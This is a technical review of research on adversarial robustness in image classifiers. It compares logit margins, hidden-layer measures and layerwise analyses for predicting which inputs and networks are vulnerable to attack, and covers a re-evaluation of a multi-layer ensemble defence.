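Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained encoders come close to this by scaling distances by a factor that is roughly constant across inputs, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. In support, they found that the distance between the features of an image and those of its closest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. The scaling factor would also have to be roughly constant across inputs for a hidden gradient to rank them correctly.

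They also warn that very long training might destroy the property. Networks trained well past zero training error approach "neural collapse", in which all images of a class have nearly the same features and the classes' weight vectors become evenly spaced. The logit margin is then exactly proportional to the feature margin, but little variation remains within a class for either to measure. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and the remaining variation may be enough.

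### Results on 47 adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 trained on CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They left out ordinary networks because an attacker can change those networks' predictions on nearly every input, which would leave few robust inputs to distinguish from vulnerable ones.

They estimated the input margins with FAB, the part of AutoAttack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They ran it on all 10,000 test images with no limit on perturbation size, then counted an image as vulnerable if its margin was at most 8/255. They checked the resulting robust accuracies against those from the full AutoAttack, and the average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

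The table gives the range across networks, including smaller tests on networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and on 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column gives the share of robust inputs that the logit margin wrongly flags when it catches 95% of vulnerable inputs.

| Networks | Budget | Kendall tau | AUROC | Robust inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
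| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
| 5 on ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |
| First exception, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Second exception, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

A tau of 0.75 means that about 87% of pairs of images are in the right order, and a tau of 0.28 means that about 64% are, compared with 50% for guessing.

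These are strong results for a score that takes almost no computation, and any hidden-layer measure has to improve on them. Most of the room for improvement is in the last column. Even on the best CIFAR networks, a filter that catches 95% of the vulnerable images also rejects about one robust image in eight.

A user also has to choose the threshold separately for each network. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the vulnerable images had a logit margin below 1.2 on one network and below 11.0 on another. Finding the threshold requires attacking some images, but a few hundred are usually enough.

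A network's robustness doesn't indicate whether its logit margin identifies vulnerable inputs well. One CIFAR-100 network had a robust accuracy of only 19% and a tau of 0.83, while the second exception had a robust accuracy of 64% and a tau of 0.43.

Both exceptions come from methods designed to widen input margins. The first is a network that Ding and colleagues trained in 2020 with max-margin adversarial training (MMA), although one of the paper's tables credits it to a different group. MMA tries to widen each training image's input margin by adjusting the perturbation budget separately for that image.

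A finding in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) may explain the first failure. The paper studies several training methods that concentrate on images near the decision boundary, and it counts MMA among them. On CIFAR-10 training images under attack, these methods produced logit margins clustered near zero, whereas standard adversarial training also produced a second group of images with large margins. If logit margins differ little between images, small variations in the encoder's stretch can easily change their order.

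MART, another method in the group, fits this explanation, because its network had the lowest tau among the other 17 CIFAR-10 networks. But an MMA network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had a tau of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.96, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

### A score learned from the features

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features at the last hidden layer. They drew 5,000 images from the training set, estimated each one's input margin with an attack, and held back 1,000 for validation. The network had five layers of 512 units and learned by minimising squared error. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

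| Network | Score | Kendall tau | AUROC | Robust inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exception | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| First exception | Feature margin | 0.32 | 0.708 | 81% |
| First exception | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51% |
| Second exception | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Second exception | Feature margin | 0.45 | 0.843 | 82% |
| Second exception | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33% |

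The pseudo-margin was far better than the logit margin on both networks. Correcting for the uneven spacing of the weight vectors, which requires no training, accounts for only a small part of the gain. On the first exception, the pseudo-margin still flagged half of the robust images, a worse result than the logit margin had on any of the other networks.

The comparison changes two things at once, though. The pseudo-margin uses several hundred features instead of the gap between two logits, and unlike the logit margin, it was trained on thousands of attacked images. A fair control would train the same predictor on the same 5,000 images but give it only the ten logits, and the paper doesn't include one.

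A predictor given only the logits could well improve on the logit margin. Suppose the ratio of logit margin to input margin on some network is 100 for cats and 50 for trucks. A cat with a logit margin of 3 then has an input margin of 0.03, and a truck with a logit margin of 2 has an input margin of 0.04. Ranking by logit margin wrongly places the cat further from the boundary. But the logits also show which class the network predicted, so a trained predictor could learn a separate ratio for each class and correct the order.

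Tau may depend on the class. When Ngnawé and colleagues calculated it separately for each class, it was high in every class on a margin-consistent network but varied widely between classes on a weakly consistent one.

If the features beat the logits in a fair test, the extra information would have to come from the parts of the features that the last layer ignores. A WideResNet-28-4 has 256 features at its last hidden layer. Ten logits can depend on at most ten directions in that space, so the features can vary along at least 246 perpendicular directions without changing the output. Those directions could indicate how strongly the encoder stretched the input, because they may reflect what kind of image it is. Subtracting the performance of the logits-only predictor from that of the pseudo-margin would measure how much they contribute.

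It is also unclear whether features help where the logit margin already works, since the paper reports pseudo-margins only for the two exceptions.

*Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) has a similar gap. Zhong and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. They called an image weak if the network classified fewer than 75% of the resulting variants correctly. They then trained a detector on the features at the second-to-last layer and compared it with a rule that flags every image the network classifies with confidence below a fixed threshold.

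On one CIFAR-10 network, the detector's F1 was 0.79 and the confidence rule's was 0.38, lower than the 0.49 for choosing images at random. But 86% of the images the confidence rule flagged were weak, compared with 83% for the detector. The rule's F1 was low because it flagged only 1,424 images when about 5,000 were weak. A looser confidence cutoff would have caught more of them, so the difference in F1 partly reflects the choice of cutoff.

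Testing the images directly worked better than either method. Zhong and colleagues applied 15 random rotations and shifts to each image and measured how much the network's predictions varied. This averaged an F1 of 0.965 over nine combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.769 for the feature detector. Random sampling suits this task because weakness depends on an average over random changes, not on the worst case.

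### Predicting vulnerability on a different network

Raina and Gales took on a harder task. They used hidden features to predict which images are easy to attack on a network that their detector had no access to. They attacked images on three ordinarily trained networks, a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. For each network, they trained a small classifier with one hidden layer to predict whether an image was attackable from the network's encoding of it. The detector's score is based on the average of the three predictions, and they tested the detector on a wide ResNet.

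With FGSM, the detector clearly beat the target network's own confidence only at finding robust CIFAR-100 images. A repeat of the test used PGD, which the detector had not trained on. This time, an image counted as attackable if the smallest successful perturbation was below 0.03, and as robust if it was above 0.10. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Score | Attackable, CIFAR-10 | Attackable, CIFAR-100 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 |
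|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network's confidence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Average confidence of the other three | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Detector on encodings of the other three | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because both scores use the same three networks. The encodings raised the F1 for attackable images by only 0.02 or 0.03. For robust images, they raised it considerably on CIFAR-100 but lowered it on CIFAR-10.

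The detector had its largest advantage over confidence on images that were robust on all four networks. Under FGSM on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.57 for these images, compared with 0.07 for the other networks' average confidence and 0.03 for the target's own. It did not help find images that were attackable only on the target. On CIFAR-10, every score had an F1 of 0.01 or lower for those images.

This comparison has the same problem as the pseudo-margin comparison, because the detector was trained on attack results and the confidence scores were not. Softmax probabilities also saturate, which makes confidence a weaker baseline than the logit margin, especially for finding robust images. Raina and Gales didn't test the logit margin or a detector trained only on the three networks' outputs.

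The detector never uses the target network, so its predictions must rely on properties that make an image hard to defend on many networks. Some of these properties can be measured without a trained classifier. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) scored images by object texture intensity, which is the total edge strength inside the main object divided by the size of the image. Images of small objects with faint texture get low scores.

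They ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by this score and attacked the lowest tenth, creating the perturbations on one network and testing them on others. The average success rate was 13.4% higher than for randomly chosen images, and 12.2% higher when the targets were adversarially trained. However, they counted an attack as successful whenever the target misclassified the attacked image, even if it had already misclassified the original. Small, faint objects are harder to recognise even without an attack, so some of the difference may not be due to the perturbations.

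A detector trained on hidden features could be picking up the same visible properties, so a score like this one would be a useful baseline alongside the logits.

### Measures at the middle layers

The last hidden layer is an unpromising place to look for information beyond the output, because only one linear map separates the two. Middle layers could provide more. The formula for the feature margin extends to any layer $k$ if the weight difference is replaced by the gradient of the logit gap at that layer:

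$$d_k = \min_{j \ne i}\; \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|\nabla_{h_k}(f_i - f_j)\|}$$

At the last hidden layer, the gradient is $w_i - w_j$ and $d_k$ is exactly the feature margin. At the input, $d_0$ is a first-order estimate of the input margin, which CLEVER also estimates, using many samples. At a middle layer, the denominator accounts for how much the later layers amplify a change, but not for how much the encoder does.

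The middle-layer estimate should therefore rank inputs better than the logit margin if most of the variation in stretch across inputs comes from the later layers. If most of it comes from the earlier layers, the estimate could be no better than the margin, or worse. $d_0$ is also a close competitor to the middle-layer estimate, because continuing the backward pass to the input takes little extra computation.

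A short literature search found no experiment that compares the gradient or curvature of the loss at a middle layer with the logit margin on the same inputs. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares margins at hidden layers with margins at the input, but uses them to predict how well whole networks generalise.

The closest evidence concerns a different hidden-layer measure. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how early in a network the prediction for an image settles. At each of several layers, they found the 30 training images whose hidden representations were most similar to the image's and took the most common label among them. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. An easy image might have a depth of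 2, and a confusing one a depth of 12.

They trained 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged each test image's depth and margins over all 25. Images with greater depth had smaller margins. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin and −0.70 with the logarithm of the logit margin.

The middle layers contain information about vulnerability, but it may be the same information that the logit margin provides. The amount that depth adds depends on the correlation between the logit margin and the input margin, which the paper doesn't report. After controlling for the logit margin, the correlation between depth and the input margin would be −0.55 if the two margins have a correlation of 0.5, but only −0.19 if they have a correlation of 0.9.

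This experiment also estimated the input margins to first order instead of measuring them with attacks. Each estimate is a logit gap divided by a gradient norm, so anything that correlates with the logit margin will tend to correlate with the estimate too.

Another result suggests that middle layers can contain information that the output has lost. Baldock and colleagues picked 100 CIFAR-10 images whose predictions a ResNet18 settled in late layers when the images were held out of training, but in early layers when they were included. The network classified only 25% of them correctly, while the nearest-neighbour method at the fourth layer got 98% right. But this selection favours images whose early-layer representations already match the correct class, and the test measured accuracy, not vulnerability to attack.

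## At which layers does an attack take effect?

Experiments to locate an attack's effect inside a network have produced conflicting results. Retraining parts of a network suggests that attacks take effect in the early layers. Images regenerated from each layer's activations lose accuracy from the first layer onwards, but simple classifiers attached to the layers can keep giving the correct class until the last few layers. These experiments measure different things, and none measures the slope of the loss, but they are relevant to where smoothness should be measured.

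### Retraining part of a network

If the early layers cause the vulnerability, making only those layers robust should protect the whole network. Siddiqui and Breuel tested this on two VGG and two ResNet image classifiers in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They split each network into six modules at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. Starting from a network trained on ordinary images, they reset some modules to random weights and retrained them on adversarial examples made with PGD, keeping the rest frozen. They also did the reverse, retraining parts of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images. They then attacked every network with 200 steps of PGD.

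On CIFAR-10, the networks resisted the attack only if their early layers had been trained on adversarial examples. Retraining just the late modules wasn't enough. In the reverse experiment, retraining the first two modules on ordinary images removed the network's robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. Retraining ResNet-18 one layer at a time brought the largest gain at the first layer, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

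Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. Their ImageNet results support this less clearly, because the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also mattered. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) gives stronger evidence against the claim. Training only the second and third blocks on adversarial images, with the first and last blocks frozen, gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training of the whole network.

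A remedy may also work at a different layer from the one where the loss is steepest. Late layers depend on the features that early layers produce, so if an attacker can give a photo of a cat nearly the same early features as a photo of a dog, no later layer can reliably separate the two. A correction in an early layer protects every layer after it.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found the same asymmetry in transformers. Neutralising the attack's effect in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, but neutralising it only in the late layers left accuracy near zero. This would happen no matter where the network amplifies the perturbation most, because neutralising the attack in the first layer leaves later layers nothing to amplify.

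### Regenerating an image from each layer

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the layers where an attack corrupts the information needed for classification. Their method, InterpretGAN, trains a generative network for each layer. It turns that layer's activations into a realistic image that the classifier should put in the same class as the original. The test then has three steps:

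1. Attack an image and record the activations at layer $i$.
2. Generate a new image from those activations.
3. Classify the new image with the original network and record the accuracy, $a_i$.

The new image should reflect the damage done up to layer $i$, without the parts of the perturbation that affect only later layers. The vulnerability of layer $i$ is the accuracy lost since the previous layer, $a_{i-1} - a_i$, with $a_0$ set to 100%. The table shows results for two networks trained on MNIST and attacked with 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3.

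| Layer | Accuracy, ordinary | Points lost | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolutional 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolutional 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolutional 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
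| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In the ordinary network, the first two layers account for about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that layers are more vulnerable when they discard more information. The second and fourth layers include max pooling, which keeps only the largest of every four values. The attack changed which value was largest in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling step and 18.1% at the second.

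They then replaced max pooling with average pooling, which uses all four values, and trained the networks adversarially. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD rose from 82.0% to 87.5% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, from 45.7% to 47.1% for VGG16 and from 51.7% to 52.6% for a WideResNet.

The method may exaggerate the damage at the first layer. The calculation starts from 100%, so it also counts any mistakes the generator makes on unattacked images as damage at that layer. In the adversarially trained network those mistakes can't exceed 4.9 points, but that limit doesn't carry over to the ordinary network, which has its own generators. Turning first-layer activations into an image also takes several extra convolutional layers, and the perturbation might cause errors in those too. The later layers need far less processing before the generator.

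### Reading a class from each layer

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) used a simpler readout, a linear classifier (called a probe) trained on the activations of each layer. The network was a frozen ResNet152 that had been trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They then attacked its final output with a budget of 8/255.

The attack only slightly reduced the probes' accuracy, except at the last few layers. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only at those layers. If the attack made the network label a dog as a car, for example, the middle-layer probes would usually still label it as a dog.

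But attacks can also fool the middle layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one layer's probe, its accuracy fell to zero, while probes far from it mostly stayed accurate. The layers formed roughly three groups (early, middle and late), and attacks on one group generally didn't fool the others. A correct classification at a middle layer therefore shows only that the layer withstood an attack aimed elsewhere in the network.

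Smaller networks preserved less of the original class. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an image's features at each layer with the average features of every class. If the method flagged an image as attacked, it classified the image by a vote of three middle layers. On ResNet-18, this system classified 46.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, versus 4.9% for the ordinary output. But Sun and colleagues chose the three layers by their accuracy on attacked images, which favours the method, and they reported no attack aimed at the vote.

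A comparison without probes also found that attacked images separate from their originals late in the network. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping neighbours close together where possible. They counted how many attacked images stayed closer to their clean originals than the nearest clean image of another class. In a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, nearly all did in the first layers, but under a budget of 8/255, almost none did after the first block of the third and final group.

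Siddiqui and Breuel drew similar maps for a ResNet-50 and found a difference between clean and attacked activations after the first block. They compared the two sets of activations as a whole instead of pairing each attacked image with its original. An attack might leave a recognisable pattern in the early activations while changing each image's activations too little to resemble those of another class.

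### Why the answers differ

An attack can shift the activations at one layer enough to cause a misclassification, but change the label only at a later layer. Suppose it shifts a middle layer's activations by 1 in a direction $v$ and by 0.1 in another direction $u$. The probe at that layer has a margin of 2, which falls by 1 per unit along $u$ and doesn't depend on $v$, so the margin drops to 1.9 and the probe's label stays the same. The network's logit margin is 3 and falls by 5 per unit along $v$, so the shift along $v$ lowers it to $-2$ and changes the network's label.

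The probe's margin ends at 1.9, so its answer stays correct, but the network's margin ends at −2 and its label flips. The harmful shift was already present in the middle layer, along $v$, a direction the probe didn't use. A generator trained on the same activations might use $v$ and produce an image of the wrong class. Retraining the later layers to ignore $v$ would stop this attack, but not a new one along $u$ if the early layers let an attacker produce a large shift there.

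The difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results could also come from the size of the attack. Zheng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, almost ten times the 8/255 that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used. The two groups' networks also differed greatly in depth, so comparing the experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, came closer to measuring how much each layer amplifies a perturbation. Let $d_k$ be the squared distance between the clean and attacked activations at layer $k$, divided by the number of units. The growth factor from one layer to the next is $d_{k+1}/d_k$. They used harmless changes to the image (crops, flips and random noise) to set a limit on this factor for each pair of neighbouring layers.

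Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some point in the network, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of all the factors. Growth multiplies from layer to layer, so this 70% is not a share of the total growth. For example, with factors of 14, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 70% of the sum, but the other three together still multiply the growth by eight.

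These results suggest that attacks often grow in a few large steps, although Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting. The growth factor measures only distance, so a large factor doesn't imply a steep slope. Computing the growth factor also requires an attacked copy of the image.

### The defence built on middle layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this finding. If an attack on the output leaves the middle layers mostly correct, fooling many layers at once should be harder than fooling the output alone. Their network receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and combines the probes' scores by a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across layers from all of that class's scores. It then takes the third-highest score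 for each class, so one or two badly fooled layers can't decide the result.

They reported that combining three such networks gave robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The best earlier result on CIFAR-100 was about 43%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained a single network with the released code and attacked it more carefully. The table shows the network's robust accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255 as they improved the attack.

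| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Compute the attack on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The defence's randomness made the loss surface so spiky that its gradients were of little use to an attack, and CrossMax also hid useful gradients. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attack usable gradients, and the resulting perturbations also worked against the original defence. A slope or curvature measured at one point on such a surface would mostly reflect the noise.

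An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but it contained a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that each round of the attack started from the previous round's output and added up to another 8/255, so the perturbation could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. The table's figures come from the corrected version. For a stronger network that used all 54 layers, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with the correct budget.

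The re-evaluation doesn't contradict the original observation about middle layers, because Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment behind it. In that experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of an ordinary network. The new attacks disprove the further idea that an attacker can rarely fool enough layers at once within the budget. They succeeded on most images once their objective included the layers. The defence's success on the remaining 11% to 14% may not come from the middle layers at all, because the defence also changes the input.

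### Choosing a layer for measuring smoothness

A slope measured at a hidden layer doesn't include how much earlier layers amplify the perturbation, so it matters where in the network the perturbation grows. In the WideResNet that Valentim and colleagues tested, the representations of attacked images diverged from those of the originals mainly in the last group of blocks. A slope measured just before that group would include its amplification, but one measured at the penultimate layer would exclude nearly all of it. Measuring even earlier brings the slope closer to the input gradient.

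However, a large jump in the perturbation at a layer helps to rank inputs by vulnerability only if the size of the jump differs between inputs. None of these experiments tested whether it differs between vulnerable and robust clean images.

*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (2024) gives more direct evidence about which layer to use. It measures volatility, which is how much the loss changes relative to the distance between hidden representations. In language models that classify film reviews, the later layers had low average volatility, but their volatility best predicted vulnerability to word-replacement attacks. The layer where the loss changes most is therefore not necessarily the best predictor of vulnerability. These scores describe whole models, so a different layer could be best for ranking single inputs.

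The best layer for predicting vulnerability could also differ in adversarially trained networks, where curvature can peak in the middle-to-deep blocks. Since one backward pass to the input produces the gradient at every layer, researchers can compare all the layers on a sample of attacked images with almost no extra computation. They would then need to test the chosen layer on new images, because the best of many layers on one sample tends to look better than it is.

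## Can hidden-layer geometry rank whole models by robustness?

There is no good evidence yet that hidden-layer geometry can rank trained networks by robustness. The largest comparison of robustness measures covers more than 1,300 networks, but none of its measures comes from a hidden layer. The studies that measure hidden layers compare at most a few dozen networks. Most of these studies measure how the representation changes with the input, not how the loss changes with the representation.

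### What the 1,344-model study predicts

Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight training choices such as the architecture, the training method and whether training stopped early. They attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, on both training and test images.

They tried to predict the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. If a network withstands the attack on 95% of training images and 50% of test images, its gap is 45 points. An undefended network that fails on nearly every attacked image in both sets has a gap near zero, so a small gap doesn't mean a network is robust. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on training images, but none exceeded 65% on test images.

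Kim and colleagues averaged each measure over the training images. Four of the measures are most relevant here:

- The input gradient norm is the slope of the loss at the clean image.
- Local Lipschitzness is the largest change in the output, per unit of change in the input, that PGD can find within the budget.
- Estimated sharpness is the rise in the loss after a small, harmful change to the weights.
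- The margin on attacked images is the probability of the correct class minus the highest other probability, after PGD has changed the image.

The table gives each measure's Kendall tau with the gap and then with test robust accuracy, which is much closer to vulnerability. The middle column includes only networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, which excludes the undefended ones.

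| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust networks only | Test robust accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Local Lipschitzness | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The correlation of −0.42 means that networks with steeper losses at the input tended to have smaller gaps. The negative sign would be surprising only if the gap measured vulnerability. Undefended networks have steep losses and almost no gap, but they can't fully explain the correlation, which is stronger without them. Overfitting is another likely cause, because a network that fits its training images very closely has a small loss and a small gradient on those images, while its robustness on test images lags behind. But even among networks with similar losses on attacked training images,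 the gradient norm had a tau of −0.35 with the gap, the strongest of any measure.

The 0.79 for the margin is less impressive than it looks. The gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, and a network with large margins on attacked training images has high robust accuracy on those images. No network exceeded 65% on test images, so any network near 100% on training images must have a gap of at least about 35 points.

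The last column is more relevant to vulnerability itself. The gradient norm is only weakly related to test robust accuracy, and networks with sharper weight landscapes were, if anything, slightly more robust. Local Lipschitzness and the margin on attacked images are better predictors, but computing either requires running PGD on every image. With the same effort, one could attack the test images and measure robust accuracy directly.

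Kim and colleagues also found that linear regression predicted the gap better than it predicted test robust accuracy. Among robust networks, the regressions explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap and, depending on the measure, 4% to 48% of the variation in test robust accuracy.

They repeated the comparison on more than 100 published models from RobustBench. The input gradient norm and most of the margin measures kept a tau of at least 0.25 in absolute value on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but this was again a correlation with the gap. Across 30 of the CIFAR-10 models, the gap under PGD closely matched the gap under AutoAttack for all but two. One of those two was the max-margin network on which the logit margin had also failed to rank individual images.

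All these correlations compare averages across networks. Each image has its own gradient norm and margin, but the study doesn't test whether those values rank images by robustness within a single network.

### Simpson's paradox

A measure can rank networks correctly within every group but wrongly when the groups are pooled, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose someone uses the size of the weights to predict the gap for six networks.

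| Architecture | Weight size | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 30 |
| Small | 80 | 40 |
| Small | 100 | 50 |
| Large | 150 | 5 |
| Large | 170 | 15 |
| Large | 190 | 25 |

Within each architecture, larger weights always go with a larger gap, so tau is 1. Across all six networks, 6 of the 15 pairs follow that pattern and 9 reverse it, so tau is −0.2.

The real networks showed a milder version of this. One measure, the sum of the logarithms of the layers' squared weight norms, ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for WideResNet-28-10, regardless of the gap. Its tau with the gap was 0.18 across all networks but averaged 0.37 within a single architecture.

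Averaging over groups doesn't solve the problem. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* introduced a score that averages tau over small groups of networks that differ in only one training choice. When that choice has only two options, each group contains two networks, so its tau can only be 1 or −1. For example, networks were adversarially trained with either one or ten attack steps. Across these pairs, the input gradient norm had an average tau of −0.62 (standard deviation 0.78), so tau was −1 in about 81% of the pairs and 1 in the other 19%. The average doesn't show which training settings produced the exceptions.

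Kim and colleagues therefore also did the reverse, holding one choice fixed and computing tau across all the networks that share it. This helped explain a conflict with earlier work on boundary thickness, which measures how gradually the predicted probabilities change between an image and its adversarial example. Boundary thickness had a tau of −0.02 with the gap over all 1,344 networks, but the correlation was strong among networks trained with standard adversarial training, the only kind the earlier work had compared. A measure that ranks networks well within one training method may therefore be useless for choosing between methods.

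### The weight-curvature index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, proposed a new measure for predicting the gap:

$$\text{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_k)}$$

Here $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on attacked training images with respect to those weights. Each term is the square root of a layer's relative sharpness, so the index extends that measure from the last layer to the whole network.

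The formula comes from a bound on the loss of a network with random noise in its weights. If the noise in layer $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$, the bound contains two terms for that layer, $\|W_k\|^2/(2\lambda\sigma_k^2)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(H_k)\,\sigma_k^2$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Increasing the variance shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The minimum of their sum over $\sigma_k^2$ is $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ times the layer's term in the index.

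Rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change the index. If a layer has a squared weight norm of 100 and a trace of 4, its term is 20. Multiplying its weights by ten raises the squared norm to 10,000 and lowers the trace to 0.04, so the term is still 20.

The derivation also avoids the main error in Walter and colleagues' bound for relative sharpness, because it uses random noise with mean zero and the gradient term therefore averages out. But Xu and Zhang still drop another term of the bound, arguing that it shrinks along with the curvature term, and they treat the loss as quadratic.

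Xu and Zhang tested the index by adversarially training a ResNet-18 on each of three image datasets and plotting the index and the gap over 200 epochs. Both rose when the network started to overfit. But each plot follows a single network, so it doesn't show that the index can rank different networks, and any two quantities that grow during training will look related. Xu and Zhang report no rank correlation. In their appendix, they define the gap as the difference between clean and robust error, which is not the gap that Kim and colleagues studied.

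Xu and Zhang then used the index to adjust the learning rate during training. The final network had a robust accuracy of 53.0%, compared with 46.4% for a network trained on the usual schedule. But the network on the usual schedule had also reached 53.0% before declining, so stopping its training early would have given nearly the same result.

The index requires the Hessian's trace at every layer, which takes a lot of computation. The index also fluctuates during training for reasons Xu and Zhang could not explain. They define it only for whole networks, so it cannot rank individual inputs.

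### Smoothness of the representation

The measures so far use the input, the output or the weights. Two other kinds of smoothness involve hidden layers. One is the smoothness of the loss at a hidden layer, which is a property of the head. The other is a property of the encoder, whose representation is smooth if the activations change little or regularly when the input changes.

By the chain rule, vulnerability to an input attack depends on both the encoder and the head. The volatility measure for language models describes the head, while the studies below mainly describe the encoder.

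### Hidden geometry under attack in 48 small networks

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared 48 networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Three networks had ordinary training. The other 45 were each trained on one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination.

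They recorded the penultimate-layer features of 1,000 test images before and after an attack, and compressed both sets together into three dimensions with a method called M-PHATE. They then computed three measures:

- Normalised displacement is the average distance that the attack moves an image's features, divided by the median distance between two clean images.
- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among the ten nearest clean images.
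- Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistical distance between the whole set of clean features and the whole set of attacked ones.

The baseline was each network's loss of accuracy under the attack it was trained on. By this standard, the networks trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack looked the most robust. But all three geometric measures, averaged over the three attacks, generally ranked them last among the defended networks at the larger budgets. At a budget of 16/255, for example, their average neighbour recovery was 55%.

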